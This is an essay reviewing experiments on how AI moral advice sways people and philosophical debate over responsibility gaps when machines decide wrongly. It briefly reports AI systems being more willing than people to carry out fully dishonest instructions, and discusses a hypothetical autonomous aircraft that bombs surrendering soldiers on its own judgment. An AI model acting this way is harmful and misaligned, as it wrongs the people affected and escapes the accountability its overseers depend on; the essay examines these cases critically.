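When the three other group members were people in the same room, 103 Polish students switched to the group's answer 43 per cent of the time. Another 138 students, in Britain, wore virtual-reality headsets and sat with three avatars. Those who were told that people controlled the avatars switched 30 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for those who were told that AI did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

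These percentages probably overstate the group's influence, because the experiment had no control group that answered twice without pressure. The group always contradicted the first answer, so a student who changed her mind on her own in those two weeks counted as having conformed. Bocian and colleagues had also deliberately chosen behaviour that people find only moderately wrong. They reply that moral judgements are fairly stable over short periods, which is true on average, but many judgements of borderline cases could still change. The comparison between the two kinds of avatar is more reliable, since such changes should affect both equally. It suggests that the "AI" label made little difference, although a larger sample might have detected a small one.

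A newer experiment adds reasons to the machine's answers. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), from a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, reports how 165 people responded to 18 dilemmas in which one person's death would save several others. A control group answered alone. Some participants joined a video call with six actors, who gave identical scripted answers. Others heard answers from what they believed was an AI system, though a hidden assistant was playing recordings of a robotic voice. Some of this last group heard only an answer, while the rest also heard a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm.

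The AI that gave only answers clearly had less influence than either the human majority or the AI that also gave reasons. The experiment found no significant difference in influence between the AI that gave reasons and the human majority. Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the human group, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with about 3 per cent in the group that heard an AI give reasons. Many people had apparently agreed with the actors out loud but disagreed on paper. One participant who heard the AI without reasons explained why they felt no such pressure from it: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

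Venerina and colleagues conclude that an AI's reasons can change people's minds, whereas a crowd mostly gets them to say what is expected. This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. No group heard a human give the same reasons, so the effect may come from the reasons rather than the AI. Each experimental group had only about 40 people, too few to show that two influences are equally strong. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the scripted answers favoured sacrificing one person to save more. Still, the experiment gives little support to the idea that people copy a machine's moral example when it gives no reasons. If the machine influenced people, it did so by giving reasons, as an adviser would, more than by serving as a role model.

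### Advice about a runaway trolley

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl ran the best-known experiment on moral advice from a chatbot, published as *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023). They asked ChatGPT several times, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They kept three answers on each side and showed each participant one of the six before asking for a judgement.

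Half the scenarios used the "switch" dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. The others used the "bridge" dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger into its path. Most people accept hitting the switch and reject pushing the stranger. Some participants were told that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others were told that the same text came from a "moral advisor".

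The advice influenced judgements in both dilemmas, and in the bridge dilemma it changed which answer the majority gave. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT made almost no difference. Afterwards, 80 per cent of participants said they would have judged the same way without advice. But the judgements participants said they would have made without it still leaned towards the advice they had read, so many of them must have been wrong. Only 67 per cent thought the other participants would have judged the same way without it.

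The size of the effect is uncertain. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 Americans but analysed only the 767 who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice. They had announced this rule in advance, and it makes sense to study people who took in what they read, but those who remembered the advice may also be those it impressed. Everyone in the experiment received advice before answering, so it can't show whether the arguments for the sacrifice or those against it had more effect.

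Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, tested Japanese participants and included a comparison group that read no advice. Of the 111 people in that group, about half approved of pulling the switch and 22.5 per cent approved of pushing the stranger. Another 1,814 people each faced one of four tasks with advice written by GPT-4 but attributed either to ChatGPT or to an expert. Their answers moved towards the advice in the switch dilemma, but the advice had no significant effect in the bridge dilemma, whichever source it was attributed to. Ikeda suggests that advice has less influence on decisions that rest on strong negative emotion.

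That explanation fits his data, but the same dilemma produced a large effect in the American experiment. The results may differ because the texts or samples differed, or because Ikeda analysed everybody, including people who had barely read the advice. He also used a separate comparison group, which answered three weeks earlier and worked through all four tasks. The safest conclusion is that a chatbot's arguments can shift judgements on a question that already divides people, and that nobody yet knows how far they can shift a firm conviction.

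Ikeda's other tasks suggest that advice also affects decisions that aren't moral ones. For example, it changed people's choice between a male surgeon with 20 years of experience and a female surgeon with 30. Participants who generally find decisions difficult followed advice more, whether it came from experts or ChatGPT. Participants' trust in AI made no difference, which would be surprising if people followed a chatbot because they think highly of it.

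### Advice to cheat

Unlike studies that ask about imaginary trolleys, *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of advice when participants could earn money by lying. They rolled a die in private and reported the result. The payment rose from 50 pence for a one to £3 for a six, though only a random tenth of participants received it. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports from a large group should average 3.5, so the researchers could measure how much each group lied.

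The researchers first paid other people to write short texts advising either honesty or a false report. They then trained GPT-J, an early open-source language model, on these texts and had it write similar ones. Human coders removed anything incoherent from both sets. In the main experiment, 1,817 people read a text by a human, a text by the model, or no text at all. Some readers knew whether a human or the model had written their text, while others knew only that the two were equally likely.

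People who read no advice reported an average of 3.98, so some were already lying. The table gives the averages for people who did not know the source.

| Advice | Written by the model | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| Report a higher number | 4.59 | 4.58 |

Advice to lie therefore raised reports by about 0.6, while advice to be honest had no detectable effect. Advice from the model and from human writers had the same effect. Telling people that a machine had written the advice did not protect them either, and they reported 4.61 on average. When Leib and colleagues asked people who had not been told the source to guess it, they were right half the time, as expected by chance. An earlier experiment from the same project, *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), used the older GPT-2 model and had participants roll dice in pairs. Human and AI advice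 corrupted people equally there too.

The pattern suggests that people used the advice as an excuse. Participants earned more by lying, and advice to lie made that easier, while following advice to be honest meant giving up money. Those who had read advice to lie also thought lying more acceptable, more common and easier to justify than those who had read advice to be honest. The advice may have worked by changing these beliefs, but participants answered questions about them after reporting their rolls, and people who have just lied have a motive to think that everyone does it. Participants held themselves mostly responsible, with an average of 28 on a scale from 0 (entirely their own responsibility) to 100 (entirely the adviser's), whether the adviser was a person or a machine.

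These results bear on Sparrow's claim that moral advice with no life behind it all too often fails to motivate people. The machine's advice to be honest did fail, as he would expect, but advice to be honest was just as ineffective when a person wrote it, and the machine's advice to lie worked very well. Sparrow could fairly answer that the human advisers were anonymous strangers whose lives the participants knew nothing about. A proper test of his claim would compare a chatbot with an adviser whom the participants know and respect, such as a grandmother or a priest.

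### How good is the advice?

Some researchers have hoped that machines would correct human moral weaknesses. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* describes proposals for "ethics machines" that would direct people's behaviour or override their decisions. Supporters argue that machines are more impartial and consistent than people. If people follow a chatbot's advice about as readily as a person's, it matters a good deal whether these hopes are justified.

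In 2021 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, led by Liwei Jiang, released Delphi, an early attempt at a general moral adviser. It was a language model trained on people's judgements of everyday situations. Users could type in almost any action and receive a verdict such as "it's wrong". According to Brown Political Review's *Artificial Ethics*, the first version rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a Black woman. After such answers spread on Twitter, Delphi's makers released updated versions with stronger guards against prejudice.

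Better filters could remove the most offensive answers, but critics including Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) objected to the whole approach of building models that return a moral judgement on any text. One difficulty is that such a model learns from people's opinions about right and wrong, and a majority can be mistaken. Presenting the majority's opinion as a verdict makes the mistake look like a finding. An article in Nautilus adds that training takes so much text that some of it will be old and reflect the morals of its period. The article suggests that designers may have to put in some moral principles directly, which raises the question of whose principles to use.

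Later chatbots explain their answers and rarely say anything as crude as Delphi did, so their faults are harder to notice. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, compared several models with samples of Americans on realistic dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models gave more altruistic answers than the people did. But they showed a stronger omission bias, the tendency to prefer doing nothing even when acting would lead to a better result.

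Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", whatever the question was. A woman who discovers that a colleague is falsifying expenses might ask such a model whether she should report him and be told no, then ask whether she should keep quiet and be told no again. The people in the study did not share this bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder found both biases again using everyday dilemmas from Reddit, and traced them to the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Newer models may behave differently, but users can't easily check, because they normally ask a question only once.

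Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive even to trivial changes, such as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about the moral preferences of language models don't hold up, because those findings partly reflected how researchers had laid out the options. Models also sometimes decline to take a position. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, the researchers were occasionally told that an AI has no moral preferences, and then got a choice by asking again with a standard follow-up.

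Of the two biases that Cheung and colleagues found, sensitivity to wording is more serious than the preference for inaction. Calling the preference for inaction an error assumes that letting harm happen is as bad as causing it, which many moral philosophers deny. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* similarly argues that anyone correcting a model's cognitive biases must first decide which are worth keeping. But no moral theory allows the right answer to depend on whether the question uses "report" or "keep quiet", or on how an option is labelled.

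Human advisers are inconsistent too, and philosophers have long known that irrelevant changes of wording affect people's answers to trolley problems. But a chatbot's contradictions may be harder to notice because most of its users never meet, whereas two friends who get contradictory advice from the same person may find out when they talk and tell that person.

### High ratings and low trust

Readers often think highly of what these models write. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues had Americans compare advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. The participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

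Yet people say they don't want moral advice from machines. At the University of Kent, Simon Myers and Jim Everett (one of the researchers behind the avatar experiment) ran four studies with about 2,600 people for *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (2025). Participants trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones. They particularly distrusted advisers, human or machine, who recommended whatever produced the best total outcome, and they expected machines to reason that way. Even when participants agreed with a machine's decision, they expected to disagree with it in future more often than they would with a human adviser.

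Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found both reactions in one set of experiments. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from people and from two older models in the GPT-3.5 family, each with a yes or no and a short justification. They then asked 153 new participants who or what had written each answer and whether they agreed with it. Participants identified the source correctly 64 per cent of the time for one model and 71 per cent for the other.

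In the hardest dilemmas, such as the stranger on the bridge, participants agreed more with the models' answers than with the human ones, although this was clear only for the newer model. But when Garcia and colleagues grouped the same answers by who participants thought had written them, participants agreed less with those they attributed to a machine, regardless of who had actually written them. Participants who liked a machine's answer often assumed that a person had written it.

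This may be prejudice against machines, or people who disliked an answer may have concluded that a machine produced it. The data can't separate these explanations because participants reported their own beliefs about the source, which the experimenters did not assign at random. Agreement also covered both the verdict and the reasoning. Some readers may simply have liked the newer model's answer in the hardest dilemmas, where it was less willing than people to endorse sacrificing someone.

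People can rate a machine's moral advice highly and still distrust the machine, because the rating is about a text they have read, while trust is about the source and what it will say next. Someone can reasonably admire one answer and doubt the next, particularly if the adviser may reverse itself when the question changes slightly. People may also want different things from a text and from an adviser. A thoughtful paragraph is enough for a high rating, but someone asking for help with a dying parent may want an adviser who has a stake in the matter.

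In some roles, people see a machine's lack of a personal stake as an advantage. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) describes a study of 302 people in which one group considered an AI that checks whether others follow moral rules and another considered an AI that makes moral decisions. The average preference for AI over a human was 47 in the first group and 34 in the second. People in the first group more often mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives. On Zagzebski's theory, a machine's lack of motives disqualifies it as an exemplar, but the same lack makes it attractive as an inspector, because an inspector has to be impartial and doesn't have to be someone others want to be like.

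Distrust seems to offer little protection once people have read the advice. In the trolley and dice experiments, people who knew the advice came from a machine followed it about as much as those who thought it came from a person or didn't know the source. Someone may sincerely say that she would never take moral advice from a chatbot and then adopt its argument as her own, as many participants in the ChatGPT experiment apparently did. Distrust probably matters more when people are deciding whether to ask a chatbot or another person. These experiments couldn't measure that choice because they gave everyone the advice.

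### Does a machine do what it recommends?

A machine could give good moral advice and still be a poor role model if it didn't follow that advice itself, like a father who lectures his children about honesty but lies on his tax return. Researchers have begun to compare models' moral judgments with the choices they make.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) examined situations in which fairness can conflict with loyalty to someone close. It asked models what would be morally right, what a person would probably do, and what the model itself would decide. The models consistently called the fair option right and decided accordingly, but they predicted that loyalty would often sway people. The match between the models' judgments and decisions is reassuring, but the paper cautions that advice can seem detached from real life if it ignores how people treat their friends and families.

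But a choice in a hypothetical dilemma is a weak test of conduct. A woman who reports her brother to the police may lose him, so her decision shows something about how much she cares about fairness. A model risks no such loss when it chooses to report an imaginary brother. Its choice is close to a second statement of opinion, so it's not surprising that it agrees with the first.

A better test is what a model does when someone gives it a task and would profit from dishonesty. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that machines are often more willing than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. The same system might then recommend honesty to one user and cheat for another. A person who did that would lose her standing as a role model once people found out.

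## When a machine decides wrongly, is anyone responsible?

When a machine does harm, people usually look for someone responsible, such as an owner who misused it or a manufacturer who built it badly. Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over whether people might find no one responsible even if they knew all the facts. If that can happen, the woman whose benefit claim the system refused may have suffered a wrong for which nobody is to blame.

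### The lift on the 34th floor

The argument for responsibility gaps comes from Matthias (2004), *The responsibility gap*. He starts with how people ordinarily divide responsibility between a machine's manufacturer and its operator. A man who burns down his house with a candle is alone to blame, because everybody knows that candles can start fires, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes. For a more complicated machine, the manual takes the place of this common knowledge. An operator who switches the machine on accepts responsibility for the behaviour the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible for any other behaviour.

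This arrangement depends on someone being able to predict what the machine will do. Matthias describes a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will become as short as possible in the long run, but it can't predict what the lift will do on a given day.

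Matthias argues that programmers have lost control in stages. When they wrote out every instruction, any mistake was theirs, and they could find and correct it. A neural network's knowledge is spread over a large set of numbers, so engineers have to infer its behaviour from tests. A system that keeps learning in use, as the lift does, may have changed since it was tested. It also learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of its normal operation.

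The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose something else.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. So neither of them is responsible for what it does.
4. The machine is not a moral agent, so it is not responsible either.
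5. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias says little about the machine's own status because he takes the responsibility gap to concern the people around it. He also doesn't find it strange in itself that nobody should be responsible. He imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss as it does for other accidents. He worries that learning machines will make such cases increasingly common, and that people depend on these machines too much to give them up.

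Matthias deals very quickly with two possible replies. The first is that the manufacturer might be to blame for selling the lift without a proper warning, which he calls a different point. The second is that the manufacturer might know that 97 per cent of lifts perform almost perfectly. He answers that this figure doesn't rule out errors, and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible. Much of the later debate is about whether he dismissed these replies too quickly.

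### The surrendering soldiers

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied the argument to war before Sparrow wrote about Adam and the app. In its example, an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its targeting works, its orders are clear, and it recognises that the men are surrendering. It bombs them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes.

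The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army took on that risk. And the more the weapon learns for itself, the less its choices reflect what the programmers wrote. Sparrow thinks that blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He also thinks it would be unfair to blame the officer who sent the weapon for the deaths if it chooses its own targets, because her orders then influence what it does but do not determine it.

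The remaining candidate is the machine itself. People could hold it responsible only if they could punish it, and Sparrow argues that punishment requires real suffering, of a kind that could move others to pity. If people punished the machine for a bombing and then learned that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, they would have to feel that they had wronged the machine and owed it compensation. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this standard. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

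Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who makes decisions of his own but doesn't understand them well enough to deserve punishment. Unlike Matthias, he also relies on the moral premise that in a just war somebody must be able to answer for each killing, because otherwise an army treats its enemies like vermin. An army that uses such weapons must either leave some deaths unanswered for or punish an officer for something outside her control, so Sparrow concludes that armies should not use them.

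Responsibility depends largely on how independent the machine is. Sparrow grants that an officer who fires long-range artillery answers for shells that miss, and he sees the autonomous weapons of his day as similar. He sees a gap in responsibility only when a machine has something like aims of its own and picks targets based on them. The benefit system has no aims, so nobody at the agency can use that gap as an excuse. Sparrow thinks that requiring a person to approve every strike would avoid the problem for a time, but he also points out that a pilot may approve a strike because a computer has wrongly labelled an aircraft as hostile, and it is then unclear how far the pilot is responsible. The caseworker who reads a one-line result is in much the same position.

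### Who wronged the applicant?

The benefit case is a good test of Matthias's argument, because the firm, the agency, the caseworker and the system all had some part in the refusal.

The firm's engineers could have foreseen this kind of mistake, though not this particular refusal. They had reason to test for it, because a system trained on the staff's past decisions would copy any tendency to be too hard on people whose illness comes and goes. They could have run the system on a hundred old files of such people and checked its answers against the legal test. Unlike the lift, the system stopped learning before the agency began to use it, so the result would have stayed valid.

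The firm has a defence if it told the agency about this weakness, just as Sparrow's programmers do if they warned the army. We then have to consider the agency's director, who controlled whether to use the system and for which claims. Suppose the firm's documents told him that four in every hundred refusals would be wrong. He was deciding how to treat thousands of people, so he needed that error rate even if, as Matthias would say, it doesn't predict what will happen to her. If he never asked for it, he is at fault for not knowing it.

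Whether the caseworker is to blame still depends on whether she was free to overrule the result and had time to read the file.

The system caused the refusal, but it did not understand what losing the money would mean. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, add that it makes no sense to hold something responsible if other people's reactions cannot affect it. They are reluctant to rule out machines that feel. They ask whether it would still be nonsense to say that a robot could one day feel pain if a scientist replaced a person's nerve cells one by one with chips that did the same work. But no present machine can be affected by people's reactions in the way responsibility requires, and feeling would not be enough, since nobody holds a dog morally responsible for knocking over a vase even though dogs feel pain.

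In the most natural version of the story, somebody is to blame. For nobody to be at fault, the firm would have to test the system thoroughly on such illnesses and find nothing wrong, the director would have to ask the right questions and get honest answers, and a rule would have to bind the caseworker to the result. The system might then refuse the woman because her hospital writes dates in an unusual format, which nobody would have thought to check. That case would be much like the one of the vehicle on Mars.

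Long before this point, the applicant may feel that nobody is responsible, because everyone she asks refers her to someone else. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish it from a responsibility gap. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had not checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. It is very hard to say how much blame each person deserves, but that doesn't mean nobody deserves any.

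### More than one gap

So far the question has been who deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this is only one of at least four problems, and the only one Matthias described. They also think he overemphasized machines' ability to learn, since a large bureaucracy can create responsibility gaps without a learning machine. The table applies their distinctions to the benefit case.

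| Gap | What is missing | Does the benefit case open it? |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen this kind of error |
| Moral accountability | Someone involved who can explain the decision to the person affected | Yes, if the caseworker sees only a one-line result |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain and justify the decision to a public body | Yes, if the agency cannot find out how the firm's system works |
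| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent such harm, and are able and willing to do it | Probably, given that nobody checked |

The gap in moral accountability arises most easily. When the applicant asks why she doesn't qualify, the caseworker can only repeat the result. The caseworker couldn't explain a correct refusal either, so this gap doesn't depend on a mistake. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who can't tell a patient why a diagnostic system reached its answer.

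Public accountability means that officials must answer to bodies such as courts and parliaments. In a traditional agency, caseworkers who met applicants had a good deal of discretion. Software moves much of that discretion to programmers and data analysts, whose work is harder to inspect and who often work for private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not explain the failures of the benefit systems they ran for some American states.

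A gap in active responsibility exists before anything goes wrong, and it can take two forms. In the first, an engineer may believe that her job is to match the staff's past decisions and that the effect on sick people is someone else's concern. In the second, a caseworker may know that she ought to read the file but lack the training to question the result or the courage to slow down the queue.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the lawyer John Danaher draws on psychological evidence that people who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. As robots cause more of the harm, he argues, people will keep looking, but the robots will not deserve punishment and there may be no person who does. Danaher thinks this retribution gap is much harder to close than gaps in legal liability, presumably because compensation, unlike punishment, does not require a guilty party.

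Kraaijeveld (2020), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, replies that these intuitions about punishment are unreliable and can't justify blaming anyone. Even if he is right, the desire for punishment would remain, and Danaher's gap consists of a desire that nothing properly satisfies. A similar gap could arise in the benefit case even when somebody is culpable. If the applicant lost her income for a year and the only fault anyone can find is that an engineer skipped a test, the engineer deserves some blame, but probably much less than she wants to see.

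### A formal version

Some logicians have tried to define responsibility gaps precisely enough to prove things about them. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, consider *n* decision-makers who act in a fixed order, each knowing what the earlier ones did. A formula γ is true if the outcome is acceptable and false if it isn't. Decision-maker *i* is "counterfactually responsible" if two things hold:

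1. The outcome was unacceptable.
2. Given what everybody before *i* did, *i* had an option that would have guaranteed an acceptable outcome, whatever everybody after *i* did.

If *vᵢ* stands for the choice that *i* makes, the second condition is

∃*vᵢ* ∀*vᵢ₊₁* … ∀*vₙ* γ

which reads "there is a choice for *i* such that, for all later choices, the outcome is acceptable". A decision procedure has a gap if some series of choices leads to an unacceptable outcome for which nobody is responsible in this sense.

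Their clearest example is an innocent prisoner on death row. In many American states, he escapes execution only if a clemency board supports his petition and the governor then grants it. The board can never guarantee that the prisoner lives, because the governor may still refuse, so the board is never responsible for his death. If the board supports the petition and the governor refuses it, the governor is responsible, because granting it would have saved the prisoner. If the board rejects the petition, the governor can do nothing, and the prisoner dies without anyone being responsible.

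Changing the order does not help here, but it can in other cases. Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition, and their team must send a man and a woman in costumes of the same colour. If all three choose from red, white and blue at the same time, nobody can guarantee a match. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if the team fails. Checking for gaps is much harder in larger procedures. Jiang and Naumov prove that this problem is Π₃-complete, which places it in a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

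The clemency example contains no machine, which supports Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's view that machines did not create the problem. It also shows that the definition of responsibility is very demanding. Most people would blame a board that turned down an innocent man for no good reason, and the chance that the governor would have refused anyway is a poor excuse. Jiang and Naumov mention another definition, under which the board is responsible because its refusal made the execution certain, so there is no gap.

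Their definition captures only part of the control condition and leaves out knowledge. In their example, one author's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind. The uncle is counterfactually responsible for the crash because he could have prevented it by driving on, while the lorry driver could not have stopped in time. The uncle would count as responsible even if he had never noticed the lorry. Responsibility under this definition also doesn't depend on whether he deserves blame, and a man who brakes at a yellow light because he wants to obey the law seems to deserve very little.

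The definition also doesn't require the responsible party to be a moral agent. Suppose the caseworker must follow the benefit system's result. The system acts last, and one of its possible outputs was to pay the woman, so the definition makes the system responsible and there is no responsibility gap. A gap appears only if we add Matthias's premise that a machine cannot bear responsibility. Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that, for now, responsibility for what artificial systems do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

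### Which premise carries the argument?

Few of the critics dispute that today's machines are not responsible for what they do. They object to the premises about people, and some reject the idea of responsibility those premises depend on.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace much of the disagreement to a dispute that began with the philosopher Peter Strawson in 1962. On the older view, whether people are responsible depends on capacities such as control, and it is right to blame them only if they are already responsible. Strawson argued instead that people are responsible because others treat them as responsible, through practices that include fitting resentment and gratitude.

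Daniel Tigard, as Oimann and Tollon describe him, follows Strawson and denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He thinks people can adapt their various ways of holding one another responsible to new machines. They might, for instance, require the agency to answer for every refusal, whether or not any of its staff could have predicted it. His position challenges the premise that responsibility always requires control and knowledge. The usual worry about such views is that a practice can be mistaken. Toddlers would not become blameworthy if everyone started blaming them. Tigard can reply that resentment towards a toddler is not fitting, but it is hard to explain why without mentioning what toddlers can understand and control. The same difficulty arises with a director who could not have known.

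Oimann and Tollon sort seven authors in this way and find nobody who both holds Strawson's view and believes in responsibility gaps. That helps explain why Tigard and Sparrow seem to talk past each other. It doesn't explain why Sparrow and Johannes Himmelreich disagree about whether a gap exists, because both start from the older view.

Himmelreich (2019) rejects the premise that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do harm. Oimann and Tollon read him as arguing that a commander may not control a particular death but does control the risk of it. The same is true of the director, who could have kept the system away from difficult claims.

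Lauwaert and Oimann argue that a person can be responsible for harm without having control at the moment it happens. In their example, a driver who knows that she has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She couldn't steer, but she knew the risk and chose to drive, so she is responsible. They also use Sparrow's example of a child soldier to reach the opposite conclusion from his. If an officer gives a child a gun and the child kills civilians, most people would hold the officer responsible, although he did not control what the child did.

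These examples are convincing, but they do not show that people can be responsible without any control. The driver controlled whether she got into the car, and the officer controlled whether the child got a gun. Both also took risks they plainly should not have taken. If the driver's doctor had cleared her to drive after ten years without a seizure, most people would blame her far less, or not at all. Porter allows for this difference in a thesis on delegation to machines, arguing that people who choose to delegate to a system are responsible for what it does, even if they later lose control of it, but deserve blame only if their purpose did not justify the risk. A director who chose a well-tested system for good reasons could then be responsible for the wrong refusal without deserving blame.

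Lauwaert and Oimann concede that a lack of knowledge may leave a gap in responsibility if nobody could have foreseen the consequences. The argument therefore depends on how much a person has to foresee. Matthias's remark about the lifts suggests that knowing how often a machine fails is never enough. If that were true, there would be gaps almost everywhere. A doctor who prescribes a drug that causes a stroke in one patient in ten thousand cannot know which patient it will be, but people still hold her responsible for prescribing it.

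If foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough to make someone responsible for it, most of the supposed gaps in responsibility disappear. People who send out armed machines know that civilians may die, and people who automate refusals know that some of them will be wrong. The remaining gaps involve harms of a kind that nobody could reasonably have expected, and it is difficult to say how many of these there will be. A lift can fail in only a few ways, but a language model that thousands of companies use for different jobs could fail in ways that none of them has imagined. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI, like those for buildings and bridges, is still an open question. Without such standards, it is often unclear what a firm or an agency should have foreseen.

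Matthias's argument therefore depends on the premise that a person is responsible for a machine's decision only if they could predict it in the particular case. That premise is too strong, and officials and officers have an interest in believing it. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that the most pressing danger is commanders who let machines become a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement. The director of the benefit agency could do the same by saying, truthfully, that nobody can predict what a learning system will decide about a particular woman, even though he never asked how often the system was wrong.

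## Would a responsibility gap be bad, and can human control prevent it?

Most writers on responsibility gaps assume that a gap would be bad, including many who doubt that such gaps exist. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that people should sometimes welcome one. If he is wrong, agencies that use machines need a remedy, and the usual one is to give a person the final say.

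### Choices that wrong someone either way

A doctor has two dying patients, aged 80 and 50, and can save only one. Danaher calls this a tragic choice, because two obligations conflict, neither cancels the other, and the doctor will fail somebody whatever she does. Some philosophers deny that such choices exist. They may argue that the doctor has no duty to save both, since nobody has a duty to do the impossible, or that her stronger duty is to the patient who would gain more years of good health.

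Danaher answers with a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that moral conflicts are like a choice between two holidays. A man who chooses Aruba over a summer in New York may still wonder about New York. Similarly, the doctor who saves the younger patient will go on feeling that she owed something to the older one. Williams contrasted this with correcting a mistaken belief. A man who thinks he married on a Friday drops that belief completely when he finds that the date was a Saturday.

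On this account, people cope with tragic choices in three ways. Some convince themselves that there was no conflict, which works until the facts become hard to ignore. Others decide and take responsibility, which is admirable but exposes them to guilt, and to blame for an outcome that could not have been good. Others pass the choice to someone else, but this may only move the distress, as it does with the content moderators who look at disturbing posts so that Facebook's users don't have to. A machine feels no distress, at least at present, so delegating to it could spare everyone that distress. But if the hospital lets a machine choose between the patients and then traces responsibility for the choice back to the doctor, she still bears the burden. The benefit therefore depends on accepting a responsibility gap.

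Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to think reliable. He also warns that people who delegate too often may lose their capacity for moral thought.

Lotteries already spare people some of these choices. If a raft will sink unless one of three sailors goes overboard, the sailors can draw lots, and nobody has to say whose life is worth least. A critic might therefore ask why anyone needs a sophisticated machine. Danaher agrees that a lottery is sometimes best, and says computers are good at running large ones. But when officials divide a budget among hospitals, the considerations are rarely in perfect balance, and there may be too many for one person to keep in mind. He would rather use a machine that weighs them, because a lottery would ignore what the officials know.

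That is a good reply to the critic, but it creates a new difficulty. People accept a lottery partly because it obviously doesn't weigh one consideration against another. If a machine weighs an extra year of life against the distance to the nearest hospital, somebody has chosen the weights or the past decisions from which the machine learned them. The tragic choice may then fall to that person. Danaher concedes that writing a trade-off into software can make it more visible, and suggests that designers could sometimes leave the system opaque on purpose. Yet he also says that people should delegate only when they are confident that the system engages with the trade-offs, and it is hard to see how they could be confident if nobody can tell how the system makes them.

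The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci rejects the idea that delegating to a machine removes any responsibility. If hospital managers would be responsible for a budget they drew up themselves, he sees no reason why they should be less responsible for one they asked a machine to draw up. Danaher replies that two farmers who cannot agree how to divide a field may be right to call in an arbitrator, whatever the arbitrator decides. He adds that it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for a tragic choice, with or without a machine. But if a doctor facing such a choice would not deserve blame anyway, delegating it to a machine only spares her guilt and unfair criticism. That is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that it can be good for nobody to answer for a real wrong.

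The argument doesn't help the benefit agency either. Refusing the woman was not a tragic choice, because she met the test and the law entitled her to the money. An agency might still call its mistakes tragic. Critics call such evasions "agency laundering", which means hiding one's own responsibility for an outcome by handing the decision to someone or something else. To prevent this, Danaher wants people to discuss openly whether a choice is really tragic before they delegate it. He also suggests public insurance funds to compensate anyone the machine harms.

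### Is a gap always a problem?

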